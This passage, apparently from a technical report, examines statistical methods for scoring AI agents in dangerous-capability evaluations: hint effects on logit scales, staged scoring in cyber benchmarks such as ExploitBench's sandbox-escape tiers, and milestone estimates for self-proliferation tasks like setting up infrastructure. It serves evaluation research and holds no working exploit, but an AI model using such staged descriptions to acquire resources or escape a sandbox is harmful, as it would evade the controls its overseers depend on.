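| Agent | From goal only to mechanism and component roles | From there to step-by-step guidance | Total gain | Standard error of total |
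|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.33 | 0.57 | 1.90 | 0.41 |
| Kimi K3 | 1.25 | 0.59 | 1.83 | 0.46 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.90 | 0.55 | 1.45 | 0.42 |
| GLM-5.3 | 0.90 | 0.44 | 1.33 | 0.43 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 1.03 | 0.28 | 1.31 | 0.47 |

Claude Opus 4.8, for instance, had 39 successes and 41 failures with the most guidance, and 10 successes and 70 failures with the least. The gain is ln(39/41) − ln(10/70), or 1.90. The usual approximation for its standard error is the square root of 1/39 + 1/41 + 1/10 + 1/70, or 0.41. This treats the two sets of 80 attempts as independent, but the environments are the same at both levels, so the real uncertainty is probably a little smaller.

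The agents' gains are statistically hard to tell apart. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 0.58 logits more than Qwen3.8-Max, but the standard error of that difference is about 0.62. A constant shift of 1.6 logits is within one standard error of each of the five totals.

The gap between the strongest and weakest agents also grew, from 3 environments with the least guidance to 18 with the most, and the logit scale explains some of that growth. If guidance had added 1.6 logits for both agents, the gap would still have grown to about 7, because both would have moved from the flat bottom of the curve to its steep middle. The rest of the growth could be chance, or guidance could add more logits for strong agents.

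Which model gained more from a hint in AgentCyberRange depends on the scale used. When Liu and colleagues told agents which web pages were vulnerable, GPT-5.5's average success rate rose from 16.1% to 32.1% and Kimi-2.6's from 3.0% to 12.1%. GPT-5.5 gained more in percentage points (16 against 9), but Kimi-2.6 gained more in logits (1.48 against 0.91) because its odds of success rose by a factor of 4.4, compared with 2.5 for GPT-5.5.

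These results do not yet show that the hint helps weak agents more. Kimi-2.6's starting rate is based on 10 successes in 330 attempts. The difference between the two gains is 0.58 logits, with a standard error of 0.41 if all attempts are independent. The true standard error is probably larger, because an agent looks for all of an application's vulnerabilities in one run. The other four agents gained between 0.4 and 0.7 logits, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had the second-highest starting rate, gained the least. Across the six agents, the gain neither rises nor falls steadily with the starting rate.

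### Why averaged rates understate the effect

All of these figures come from success rates averaged over many tasks. When tasks differ in difficulty, averaging the success rates before converting them to log-odds makes the hint effect look smaller than it is on any single task.

Suppose an agent has a 50% chance on half of the tasks and a 1.8% chance on the other half, and a hint lowers the difficulty of every task by 2 logits. The agent's chances rise to 88% and 12%. Its average success rate rises from 26% to 50%, which looks like a gain of only 1.05 logits. The average understates the hint's effect because many tasks are near the bottom or the top of the curve, where even a large shift hardly changes the success rate.

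Real benchmarks must also understate the effect of a hint to some degree, because their tasks range from trivial to nearly impossible. If difficulties are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2 logits, a standard approximation puts the apparent effect at about 65% of the true one. Claude Opus 4.8's 1.90 logits in ProtoArena would then correspond to about 2.9 logits on a typical environment. This estimate is also only illustrative, because nobody has published the spread of difficulties in ProtoArena.

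Results for each task remove most of this problem. In the constant-shift model, a task that an agent solves at both levels, or at neither, contains no direct information about δ. If the agent attempts every task once at each level, the best estimate of δ is the natural logarithm of the ratio of tasks it solved only with the hint to tasks it solved only without it. Claude Opus 4.8's totals of 39 successes with full guidance and 10 with little guidance are consistent with very different estimates. If 5 of the 10 were in environments where it failed with full guidance, the ratio is 34 to 5 and the estimate is 1.9 logits. If 2 were, the ratio is 31 to 2 and the estimate is 2.7 logits. If none were, there is no finite estimate. To distinguish these cases, an analyst needs to know which environments the agent solved at each level.

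Both figures are valid. *WorkWorlds* (2026), a test of agents in a simulated company, deliberately estimates the average difference between conditions across tasks. A model with a separate level for each task would have required using only eight tasks to estimate how much tasks vary. The average is a sensible measure of how much a hint raises a suite's score, but the effect within a task is the relevant figure for putting hinted and unhinted tasks on one difficulty scale.

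### When the effect depends on the task

Miao and colleagues also break their results down by type of protocol. In the 11 transport and network environments, the five agents together succeeded 5 times with the least guidance and 24 times with the most, out of 55 attempts at each level. In the 8 email environments, they succeeded 4 and 5 times, out of 40 attempts at each level. On the logit scale, the added guidance raised the success rate by about 2.0 in the first group and 0.3 in the second.

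These two groups are near the extremes of the eleven, and five agents failing on the same hard environment are not five independent pieces of evidence. The contrast is still large enough to make it doubtful that a hint shifts difficulty by the same amount on every task. A plausible explanation for the contrast is that the agents in the email environments got stuck on something the guidance did not supply.

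Outside cybersecurity, *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) shows how much a hint's value depends on whether it addresses the actual obstacle. Its agents estimate physical quantities using a simulator that may be wrong. Telling three Claude models that their uncertainty ranges were too narrow and should be wider did not help. Telling them to find the conditions under which the simulator is accurate, and to rely on data from those conditions, made their results 1.7 to 2.2 times better in a pre-registered repeat on new tasks. Both hints were one paragraph long, so a hint's length is a poor guide to its value.

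### When the effect depends on the agent

A simple model of how hints work shows why a constant shift can fail even on a single task. Suppose an agent must pass two steps to complete a task, and a hint supplies the first. Without the hint, two agents each pass the first step 20% of the time. One passes the second step 50% of the time and the other 90%. All figures here are illustrative.

| Chance of passing the second step | Success without the hint | Success with the hint | Gain in logits |
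|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 50% | 2.2 |
| 90% | 18% | 90% | 3.7 |

The hint does the same thing for both agents: it removes a step that they fail four times out of five, and so multiplies the chance of success by five. In logits, however, it is worth far more to the stronger agent. If p₁ and p₂ are the chances of passing each step, the gain is

ln(1/p₁) + ln((1 − p₁p₂)/(1 − p₂))

The first term is 1.6 logits for both agents. The second is close to zero for an agent that nearly always fails the remaining step, and it grows without limit as p₂ approaches 100%.

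The gain can also be smaller for stronger agents. If the stronger agent passed the first step 80% of the time, the hint would raise its success rate from 72% to 90%, a gain of only 1.3 logits, because the agent could usually pass that step without the hint. Whether strong or weak agents benefit more therefore depends on which step the hint supplies and which agents can already pass it.

The first web hint in AgentCyberRange nearly removes a step, since it gives agents the addresses they would otherwise have to search for. With it, GPT-5.5's success rate doubled and Kimi-2.6's quadrupled. If the hint only removed the search, then without it GPT-5.5 had been reaching the right page in about half of the cases in which it could exploit the flaw, and Kimi-2.6 in about a quarter. This estimate is rough because the hint also shows agents which flaws will earn credit.

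ProtoArena's results do not distinguish between the two accounts. Multiplying each agent's success rate by about 3.4 fits the five pairs of totals roughly as well as adding 1.6 logits does. The two rules give similar predictions at the low success rates in this benchmark, but their predictions differ for stronger agents. For an agent that succeeds 25% of the time with little guidance, adding 1.6 logits predicts 62% success with full guidance, while multiplying by 3.4 predicts 85%.

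An analyst can capture such differences by adding a term that lets the hint effect vary with ability. *The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* (2026) does something similar for human students. Its model includes a term for how differently a type of hint affects novices and advanced students, and it also lets the hint's effect vary from student to student.

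On a single task, a shift that changes steadily with ability is equivalent to a change in discrimination, since either one makes the curve steeper or shallower. The two models differ only across tasks. If the shift depends on ability alone, hinted tasks remain as far apart in difficulty as they were without the hint, whereas if discrimination falls, the hint also brings hard tasks closer to easy ones. Telling the two models apart requires many agents and many tasks, with results that are neither all successes nor all failures.

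If an analyst uses the same unhinted runs to measure both an agent's ability and its gain from the hint, an agent that was unlucky in those runs looks weak and also appears to gain a lot. This alone can make hints seem to help weak agents more. The analyst can avoid this bias by estimating ability from other tasks, or by using half of the unhinted runs to estimate ability and the other half to estimate the gain.

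### Shallower curves after tutoring

The clearest measurement of a change in discrimination comes from physics homework. In *Measuring student learning with item response theory*, Lee, Palazzo and colleagues (2008) studied 142 MIT students answering 58 questions in an online tutor. The tutor sometimes gave specific feedback on a wrong answer, and students could open hints or simpler subtasks at any time, though this lowered their score.

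The researchers first fitted a two-parameter model to the students' first answers, leaving out students who had opened a hint before answering. The model estimated each student's skill and each question's difficulty and discrimination. Then they kept the skills and difficulties fixed and looked for the shift that best matched the answers students gave after each kind of help. The shifts below are in standard deviations of student skill.

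| Help before the answer | Shift | Discrimination on first answers | Discrimination after this path |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, after a wrong first answer | −1.02 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Feedback on a wrong first answer | +0.34 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Hints or subtasks after a wrong first answer | +0.62 | 1.02 | 0.51 |
| Hints or subtasks before any answer | +1.87 | 0.95 | 0.49 |

With a shift alone, and discrimination held at its original value, the mismatch between curve and data was about three to five times what chance would produce. When the researchers let discrimination change too, the curves fitted all four groups within the margin of error, and discrimination was lower in every group.

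The bottom row illustrates the effect using the fitted values. For a student whose skill is two standard deviations below a question's difficulty, hints raise the expected chance of a correct answer from 13% to 48%. For a student two standard deviations above the difficulty, the chance stays at 87%. Lee and colleagues conclude that less skilled students benefited far more. They suggest that discrimination fell after feedback because the feedback depended on the particular mistake, so some students learned more from it than others.

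They describe the shift as a temporary gain in skill on one question rather than a drop in the question's difficulty. The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent because the formula uses only skill minus difficulty. For agents, a drop in difficulty is the more natural description, because the hint is part of the task and the agent itself does not change.

In the top row, students seem to have become less skilled after receiving no help. Lee and colleagues attribute this to "item-wrong bias". Students who have just answered a question wrongly are more likely than others to find that question harder than their general skill would suggest, so they also do worse than expected on the second try. The same bias affects the two groups that received help after a wrong answer, so the help was probably more effective than the table shows. It doesn't affect the students who opened hints before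 answering, but they chose to do so, and perhaps they were better at recognising when they needed help.

### What changes when the test-taker is an agent

A student who has seen a hint cannot attempt the question again as if for the first time. An agent can be reset, and every ProtoArena run starts from a fresh state, so the same agent can attempt the same task at every hint level, as many times as the budget allows. Models of human tests sometimes need extra terms for learning during the test. *A Bayesian Generalized Explanatory Item Response Model to Account for Learning* includes such terms and treats the LLTM as the special case in which nobody learns. Separate runs by a reset agent meet that condition because the agent remembers nothing from earlier attempts.

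The evaluator also decides which runs include a hint, which avoids the self-selection that complicates the tutoring results, unless agents can request hints during a run. With enough repetitions, the evaluator can measure the hint effect for one agent on one task directly, without modeling the other agents.

This advantage disappears if evaluators try to save money by giving hints only on tasks that an agent has already failed. For example, an agent with a 30% chance of solving each of 100 tasks will fail about 70 on the first attempt. If the evaluators rerun those 70 with a useless hint, the agent will solve about 21, and the hint will seem to have helped. Evaluators can avoid this by running all tasks at all hint levels, or by rerunning the failed tasks both with and without the hint.

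Agent tests cover far fewer ability levels than the study by Lee and colleagues, which had 142 students with a wide range of skill. The cyber benchmarks with several hint levels have published results for five or six agents. Extra runs make each agent's results more precise, but they don't add agents of intermediate ability. With so few agents, an analyst can hardly tell whether a hint's effect rises steadily with ability or differs between agents for unrelated reasons, such as their scaffolds.

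### Choosing between the models

A model with more parameters will always fit the data at hand at least as well as a simpler version, so a good fit is not a reason to prefer it. The usual remedy is held-out prediction, in which the analyst hides some of the results, fits each model to the rest, and checks how much probability each one assigned to the hidden outcomes. If a hidden result was a success, a model that assigned success a 70% chance scores better on it than one that assigned 40%. If task-specific shifts are mostly noise, including them will make these predictions worse.

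Which results evaluators should hide depends on what the model is for. To predict a new agent's hinted results, they should hide all of one agent's hinted runs at a time. To predict how much a hint will help on a new task, they should hide all hinted runs on one task at a time. Hiding attempts at random is a much easier test, because the data used to fit the model will usually include other attempts by the same agent on the same task at the same level.

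In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) made a similar comparison for a different kind of hint. They asked three small language models multiple-choice questions and told them that a professor, a friend or a dog thought a particular option was the answer, which could be right or wrong. They collected 200 to 500 answers per question and condition, enough to measure each shift quite precisely. On average, the suggestion raised the log-odds of the suggested answer by about the same amount whether its probability without the suggestion was 10% or 90%. Regressing hinted log-odds on unhinted log-odds gave slopes between 0.9 and 1.1, where 1 means a constant shift.

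Individual questions varied a lot around that average. To see whether the variation was predictable, Guo and colleagues hid a model's responses to one source for each question and predicted them in two ways. The first used a single shift per source. The second added a shift specific to the question and the suggested answer, estimated from the other two sources, and cut the prediction error by a factor of about three to four. A constant shift therefore describes the average effect of this kind of hint well but predicts responses to individual questions poorly.

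These results may not carry over to agent tasks. A suggested answer changes which option a model prefers, and can do so without making the question easier. A hint in a cyber test gives the agent information it would otherwise have to find, so the two-step example describes it better. In that example, the shift is not constant.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Staying in the Sweet Spot*, study hints that are closer to those in capability tests. They train language models on mathematics problems and reveal just enough of each solution for the model to succeed about half the time. To choose the amount, they fit an IRT curve to each problem, assuming that difficulty falls linearly with the share of the solution revealed. They checked the curves on 100 problems, with 100 answers at each hint level, and found that the curves could capture all the patterns they saw. The steepness varied between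 problems, so the effect of a hint depended on the task. Choosing hints with the IRT curve also gave slightly better training results than choosing them with a straight-line fit to the success rate (34.2% against 33.1% on mathematics tests for one small model).

Until a problem has been tried without a hint, their method adds an artificial data point that puts its no-hint success rate at zero. This stabilises the early fits and does little harm in training, but it would be unsafe in a test of dangerous capabilities, because it assumes a value for the quantity that evaluators most want to know.

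No published study appears to have fitted an IRT model with a hint effect to agentic tasks. Some come close. *Memphis* (2026) compares an agent's results with and without a hint on a simulated task of getting lamps made. The hint raised the average from 1.0 to 9.2 lamps per trial, but the study has no difficulty scale on which to express that effect. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) uses a logit model with terms for the hint, the evidence supplied, their interaction and the language model under test, but none for the difficulty of each question. The researchers planned a mixed model, which could have represented variation between questions, but could not fit it.

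The closest match in cybersecurity is *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), which fits a hierarchical model to agents' runs on two capture-the-flag benchmarks, with tasks grouped inside benchmarks. The hierarchical model includes the token budget, the available tools, the wording of the prompt and the temperature, a setting that controls how random an AI model's output is. It lets the effect of temperature differ between AI models, and the paper finds that a higher temperature lowered one model's success rate but not the other's. None of the runs included hints. Replacing temperature with hint level would give an estimate of the hint effect for each agent. Evaluators who already have task-by-task results at several hint levels could fit this version without running new tests.

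## Scoring partial progress and help given during a run

The models so far record only whether the agent succeeded in each run, so an agent that completes four stages out of five gets the same zero as one that never gets started. Several statistical models can handle more detailed outcomes, but they define "difficulty" differently, so an analyst has to pick one that matches how a run unfolds.

### Ordered scores and stages

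Suppose an evaluator lets an agent attempt a task, gives a hint if it fails, and a second if it fails again. *Modeling hint use and response accuracy in learning environments* (Bolsinova, Deonovic and colleagues, 2018) describes a natural score for this case: 3 for success without a hint, 2 after one hint, 1 after two, and 0 for failure throughout. These scores only rank the outcomes, so the two hints aren't necessarily worth the same amount.

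Tutz (2020), in *A Taxonomy of Polytomous Item Response Models*, builds the three standard models for ordered scores from the same success-or-failure curve. Below, Y is the score, F is the logistic function and bᵣ is the difficulty of score r. The graded response model applies the curve to the chance of scoring r or more:

P(Y ≥ r) = F(θ − bᵣ)

These difficulties can never fall as r rises, because every agent that scores 2 has also scored at least 1. The partial credit model compares only neighbouring scores:

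ln(P(Y = r) / P(Y = r − 1)) = θ − bᵣ

The sequential model describes a task with stages. It gives the chance of passing stage r for an agent that has already passed stage r − 1:

P(Y ≥ r | Y ≥ r − 1) = F(θ − bᵣ)

In this model, a later stage can be easier than an earlier one. In Tutz's example, (√49 − 9)³, subtracting 9 from 7 is easier than finding the root of 49, but a test-taker has to find the root first.

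The same results can give very different difficulty estimates. Suppose an agent with θ = 0 attempts a two-stage task many times. It fails the first stage in 50% of runs, passes only the first in 10%, and passes both in 40%.

| Model | Difficulty of score 1 | Difficulty of score 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Graded response | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Partial credit | 1.6 | −1.4 |
| Sequential | 0.0 | −1.4 |

The partial credit model gives the first stage a high value, 1.6, because few runs pass that stage and then stop before passing the second. The value does not mean that the first stage is hard, since half of the runs pass it. To find where agents get stuck, an analyst should look at the sequential difficulties.

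When hints follow failures, none of these difficulties directly measures the hints' effect. Each hint comes with another attempt, so even a useless hint seems to help. The same happens when evaluators rerun only the failed tasks. For an agent that solves a task 20% of the time, an independent second attempt alone would put the graded model's two thresholds 0.8 logits apart. Evaluators can avoid this problem by fixing hint levels before the run.

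### When the agent decides whether to ask

Some evaluators may prefer to let an agent request help. The request is then part of the result, so each task has four possible outcomes: right or wrong, with or without a hint. *Measurement of Ability in Adaptive Learning and Assessment Systems* (Bolsinova, Deonovic and colleagues, 2022) compares two ways to model these outcomes.

A tree model treats the request and the answer as separate events:

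P(asks for a hint) = F(α₁η + β₁)

P(solves with a hint) = F(α₂θ₁ + β₂)

P(solves without a hint) = F(α₃θ₂ + β₃)

Here η is the test-taker's tendency to ask for help, θ₁ is the ability to solve tasks with help, and θ₂ is the ability to solve them without it. The model can also use a single ability in place of θ₁ and θ₂. Each task has its own α and β, where α is how strongly the outcome depends on the test-taker and β is how common the outcome is overall.

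A scoring-rule model assigns each of the four results a number of points for ability. The chance of result s is proportional to

exp(aₛαθ + cₛλη + dₛ)

where aₛ is the number of points, cₛ is 1 if the test-taker used a hint and 0 otherwise, and dₛ adjusts for how common that result is on the task. The multipliers α and λ say how strongly the task reflects ability and the tendency to ask.

The researchers tested both approaches on data from Duolingo, a language-learning app where learners can hover over a word to see its translation. They developed the models on people learning Spanish, then compared them on 3,845 Portuguese speakers translating 99 English sentences. The best predictor of held-out answers was a scoring rule that gave two points for a right answer without a hint, one for a right answer with a hint, and none for a wrong answer.

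The exact rule is less certain than the general approach. In their 2018 analysis of a smaller selection from the same course, Bolsinova and colleagues found that a different rule did slightly better, one that ranked a wrong answer without a hint above a right answer with a hint. Scoring rules with a term for the tendency to ask for hints beat every tree in that analysis too.

Bolsinova and colleagues found that Duolingo learners' tendency to ask for hints had almost nothing to do with their ability (a correlation of 0.13), yet affected the data much more strongly than ability did. Counting every hinted answer as an error noticeably changed the ability estimates of many learners who used hints. The Akaike criterion, which they think tends to favour overly complex models, preferred a tree with separate abilities for solving with and without hints. In that tree, the two abilities correlated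 at only 0.69, and hinted answers depended on ability about a third as strongly as unhinted ones. This weaker dependence fits the shallower curves that Lee and colleagues found in physics tutoring. However, the models assume a constant ability, and the Duolingo learners were improving during the study.

How readily an agent asks for help probably depends on its prompt, its training and whether requests are penalized. An agent that asks out of habit will look weaker than it is if evaluators count hinted successes as failures, and may look stronger than it is if they count them as full successes. In principle, a statistical model could correct for this by including a term for the tendency to ask, but a test with a handful of agents can hardly estimate that term as well as a study of thousands of learners can.

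Evaluators can refuse a random share of the agent's requests for help, which Duolingo did not do. The refused runs would show how often the agent succeeds unaided on tasks where it requested help.

### Where agents stall in ExploitBench

Some cyber benchmarks already record which stages an agent reaches. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tests agents on 41 known flaws in V8, the JavaScript engine in Chrome. It defines 16 capabilities in five tiers and checks each one automatically, without a language model as judge. Agents receive a description of the flaw and the patch, so the benchmark measures progress with substantial hints. Each agent gets three runs of 300 turns per flaw, and a capability counts if any run demonstrates it.

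The table shows how many of the 41 flaws each agent took to each stage. The sandbox is a protected region of memory meant to contain any damage.

| Agent | Reaches the flawed code | Triggers the flaw | Gains control inside the sandbox | Gets past the sandbox | Takes over execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 |
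| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM 5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the benchmark had recorded only the final goal of running code of the attacker's choice, eight of the nine agents would have scored zero. (GPT-5.5 has one success in the last column, but it stopped just short of running such code.) Scoring by stage separates those eight into two groups. The bottom four trigger flaws but rarely or never gain control inside the sandbox, while the other four often gain control there but almost always fail to get past its boundary.

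Claude Mythos Preview passed the last stage on 18 of the 21 flaws where it had got past the sandbox. Lee and Brumley say it was also nearly certain to get past the sandbox, but they base this on the same 21 flaws, which by definition include only its successes at that stage. By their own counts, it got past the sandbox on 21 of 35 flaws, or 60%. In the sequential model, the last stage is therefore about 1.4 logits easier for this agent than the sandbox stage, with a standard error of about 0.7. The graded model couldn't show this, because its difficulties must increase from one stage to the next. Selection may explain part of the difference, since the 21 flaws on which the agent reached the last stage are probably the more tractable ones.

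The ratios are also only approximate step probabilities. According to the prompt, agents need not earn the lower capabilities first. In one run that Lee and Brumley trace, Mythos Preview apparently gained control inside the sandbox before it first crashed the program. The counts also combine three runs, so the success rate for a single run would be lower. On the 18 flaws where Mythos Preview succeeded completely at least once, the median was two complete successes in three runs.

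Help during a run can change a score even when it tells the agent nothing new about the task. Lee and Brumley also tested automatic messages that told the agent to submit something if it had not done so for 50 turns, to consolidate its progress at 75% of the budget, and to continue if it stopped early. With these messages, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 flaws instead of 13. Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 to 8, partly because more of its runs ended in technical failures, and Mythos Preview took over execution on 16 instead of 18.

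### Several outcomes from one run

Most tasks do not come with stages that a program can check. DeepRed, the benchmark in *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026), uses public write-ups of ten capture-the-flag challenges to divide each solution into checkpoints, such as finding a password or gaining initial access to the machine. One language model summarises the log of each run, and another marks which checkpoints the agent completed.

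The best pair of summarising and judging models agreed with human raters nearly as well as the raters agreed with each other (0.72 against 0.78 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement depended heavily on the summary. With one of the three summarising models, it was worse than chance whichever model judged.

The best of the ten agents, built on GPT-5.1 Codex Max, completed 35% of checkpoints on average, and the weakest completed 5%. No agent had fully solved any of the ten challenges in preliminary tests, so a pass-or-fail score would have shown little or no difference between them. The researchers excluded expensive models, so the results did not measure the strongest agents even when published.

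A checkpoint percentage depends on how finely the evaluator divides the task. Splitting an easy first checkpoint into three would raise scores even if the agents did nothing different. The percentage also depends on which route the agent takes. Al-Kaswan and colleagues chose challenges with a single solution path, and say that a challenge with several would need a separate list of checkpoints for each path.

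Checkpoints from one run also show strong local dependence. When they lie on a single path, an agent that misses the third checkpoint cannot reach the fourth. If an analyst entered ten such checkpoints into a Rasch model as separate tasks, that one failure could count as eight. The sequential model avoids this by ignoring stages that the agent never reached, but it doesn't help when one run produces several outcomes in no fixed order.

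*FrontierCS 2* (Mang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) offers a solution for that case. Its 48 tasks cover 13 areas of computer science research, and only two are in security. In nearly all the tasks, the agent gets the code behind a published paper with the main contribution deleted, and must write a replacement that beats the original on every metric. The best agent, Claude Opus 5.5, passed 58% of its runs, and there were 16 tasks that no agent passed.

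Their model uses two kinds of evidence from each run: which metrics the agent won, and the margin by which its overall score beat or missed the original's. The chance of winning metric g is

P(win g) = F(θ + u − b_g)

and the expected margin is

α(θ + u − h)

where h is the ability at which an agent would tie with the original on average. The new term is u, a run effect that says how much better or worse this run went than usual for the agent. Both formulas contain the same u, so the model treats the outcomes of one run as partly one piece of evidence. Metrics that every agent won or lost together count only once.

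The run effects have a large standard deviation, about 2 logits. Suppose a task has two metrics and an agent has an even chance of succeeding on each. If the outcomes were independent, it would succeed on both in 25% of runs. With this shared run effect, it succeeds on both in about 35%, because a run that goes well on one metric tends to go well on the other.

The margin helps estimate the difficulty of tasks that nobody passes, since it shows how close the failures came. The model assumes that a task's metrics are likely to be somewhat harder than its tie level, which keeps their difficulties finite. But the fitted noise is so large that a single margin would locate an agent's strength in that run only to within about 4 logits. Mang and colleagues consider the difficulty estimates too uncertain to rank individual tasks.

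A capture-the-flag task has no margin of failure, but the number of stages an agent passed could be used in a similar way. A run effect would also suit Cybench's guided questions, because the agent answers them in one run with a shared memory.

### Milestones and bits of help

Evaluators of dangerous capabilities measured partial progress before any of these benchmarks existed. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), by Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, included self-proliferation tasks, which test whether an agent can acquire resources or set up its own infrastructure. Agents of the time often failed, and an agent with a true success rate of 1 in 400 needs an average of 400 runs to succeed once. Phuong and colleagues therefore used a series of fallback methods.

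If no full run succeeded, they divided the task into milestones and started the agent at each one as if it had already completed the earlier ones. The estimated chance of completing the task is then a product:

P(task) = P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁) × … × P(Mₙ | Mₙ₋₁)

This method has the same structure as the sequential model, but it gives each stage its own success rate and doesn't assume a common ability underlies them. It estimates the overall success rate much more precisely when successes are rare. As an illustration, if an agent passes each of two milestones 1 time in 20, 100 attempts at each milestone give an estimate with about a tenth of the variance of one from 100 full runs. The amount of work is similar because each attempt covers only part of the task.

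The milestones for setting up a Bitcoin wallet, one of the self-proliferation tasks, were to download the software, create the wallet and generate an address. It is hard to imagine doing these in another order. In a task that involved building a product, the agent could have installed a software library before or after signing up for an online service. Phuong and colleagues found it hard to define any milestones for a third task, which involved a computer worm.

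If an agent could not pass a milestone, an expert helped it using a method called expert best-of-N. The language model proposes N next actions, the evaluator sorts them by the probability the model gives them, and the expert picks the first one that seems to make progress. Choosing the action in position i counts as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help, which is 1 bit for the first action, 2.6 for the second and 3.6 for the third. If the help adds up to b bits, the estimated chance of unaided success is 2⁻ᵇ.

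In principle, this gives help a score that depends on what the agent has just done, which fixed hint levels cannot do. When success is rare, bits can be roughly converted to logits, because one bit halves the probability of success, which lowers it by about 0.7 logits. But the conversion is useful only if the bits correspond to real changes in the success rate.

The last fallback didn't require the model to succeed at anything. Phuong and colleagues took a solution written by a human and multiplied together the probabilities that the language model gave to each successive piece of its text. The result is a lower bound on the model's chance of solving the task, because it counts only that exact text. It could be too low by many orders of magnitude.

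### Why the estimates were too low

In *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024) checked such estimates against real success rates on ten tasks easy enough to measure directly. They ran each task 100 times from start to finish and each milestone 100 times. For expert best-of-N, they used three runs per task with 16 proposed actions at each step. The table shows five of the tasks.

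| Task | Milestone estimate | Expert best-of-N estimate | Measured success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and run a short program | 0.1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Calculate a marathon runner's time to the Moon | 17.6% | 0.0% | 25% |
| Follow clues through folders | 39.2% | 0.4% | 79% |
| Calculate quantities of freon | 55.6% | 0.2% | 91% |
| Double a number repeatedly | 95.2% | 0.4% | 96% |

Milestone estimates were below the measured rate on all ten tasks, and on seven the measured rate was outside the 97.5% confidence interval. When Højmark and colleagues counted a run as successful only if the agent also submitted every milestone correctly and in order, the intervals covered nine of the ten rates. This suggests that multiplying the milestone probabilities was mostly sound, but that agents often reached the right answer while skipping or reordering milestones. The researchers had chosen highly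 sequential tasks, so they expect the error to be larger on more open-ended ones.

The expert best-of-N estimate was far too low for a simpler reason. The method counts at least 1 bit for each step, so it at least halves the estimated probability every time, even if every proposed action would have worked. The doubling task has eight trivial steps, and eight halvings give 0.4%, the estimate in the table. Importance sampling would instead weight each chosen action by its probability under the agent alone, divided by its probability when the expert chooses. On a step where almost anything works, that weight is close to 1. Halving at every step can also give an easy task with many steps the same number of bits as a hard task with few, so no formula can turn bits into success rates in general.

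The state from which an agent starts a milestone also affects the estimate. On the first task in the table, only 7 of 100 attempts passed the first milestone, and the poor quality of their work made the second milestone harder to pass. Starting the second milestone from a human-written solution raised the overall estimate from 0.1% to 4.3%, which was too high. A good starting state gives the agent both finished work and a hint about how to continue.

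As an alternative, the same researchers had the expert judge which proposed actions would make progress, and used the share that would as the success rate for the step. This came much closer, but it still gave 24% on the freon task, where the agent's real success rate was 91%. In a test of dangerous capabilities, underestimating is a more serious error than overestimating.

### Rare events and repeated attempts

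Højmark and colleagues recommended borrowing from rare-event sampling, which physicists and engineers use to estimate the chance of unlikely failures. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) does this for language models by adapting multilevel splitting. In its general form, multilevel splitting repeatedly keeps the samples closest to the rare event, generates new ones from them, and multiplies the fractions kept at each level to estimate the event's probability. The levels are somewhat like milestones, but they come from the samples rather than an expert's idea of the right route.

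That work estimates probabilities from a language model's internal activations, not from long agent runs. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the whole field as "still in its infancy". Splitting an agent's run would also require a measure of how close a half-finished attempt is to success, which is hard to define for a network attack without assuming the attack will follow a particular route.

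Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, keep the milestones and ask what an evaluator can conclude if the agent fails every attempt at every one. The answer depends on what happens after a failure. For an agent that passes each of k milestones with a small probability p, the chance of finishing within B attempts is about

B × pᵏ

if each failure sends it back to the beginning, and about

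(B × p)ᵏ / k!

if it keeps its progress, as long as B × p is small. With four milestones, a 0.1% chance at each and 100 attempts, the second figure is about 40,000 times the first (an illustrative calculation).

Their example has four milestones and ten failed attempts at each. Suppose the evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the chance of completing the task is at most 1%. If failures erase all progress, the simpler of two calculations supports that conclusion for up to 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress, the limit is only 10. Each attempt here is a try at one milestone, so 10 attempts equal two and a half passes through the task. An intruder who has found a password still has it after the next step fails, so the lower limit may often be the relevant one.

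Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues also assume that every route passes through the milestones, and that an agent never does better in a real attempt than it did from the prepared starting states. They point out that the milestone tests do not check the second assumption. The first assumption failed in most of Højmark's tasks.

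## Estimating difficulty from human time and task features

When every agent fails a task, the results show only that the task is too hard for all of them. This happened in many ProtoArena environments at the level with the least guidance. To give such tasks a finite difficulty, an analyst needs information beyond the agents' results. Researchers have mostly tried two sources: how long the task takes a skilled person, and features of the task's description.

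### METR's time horizons

METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems, developed the best-known measure based on human time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, applied it to 170 tasks, mostly in software and machine learning. The method has four steps:

1. Skilled professionals attempt each task while METR times them. The task's human time, t, is the geometric mean of the successful attempts.
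2. Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and every attempt counts as a success or a failure. If a task has a continuous score, METR sets the pass mark at human performance.
3. For each agent, the researchers fit a logistic curve that predicts success from the logarithm of human time.
4. They read off the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. This is the agent's 50% time horizon, h.

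The fitted curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

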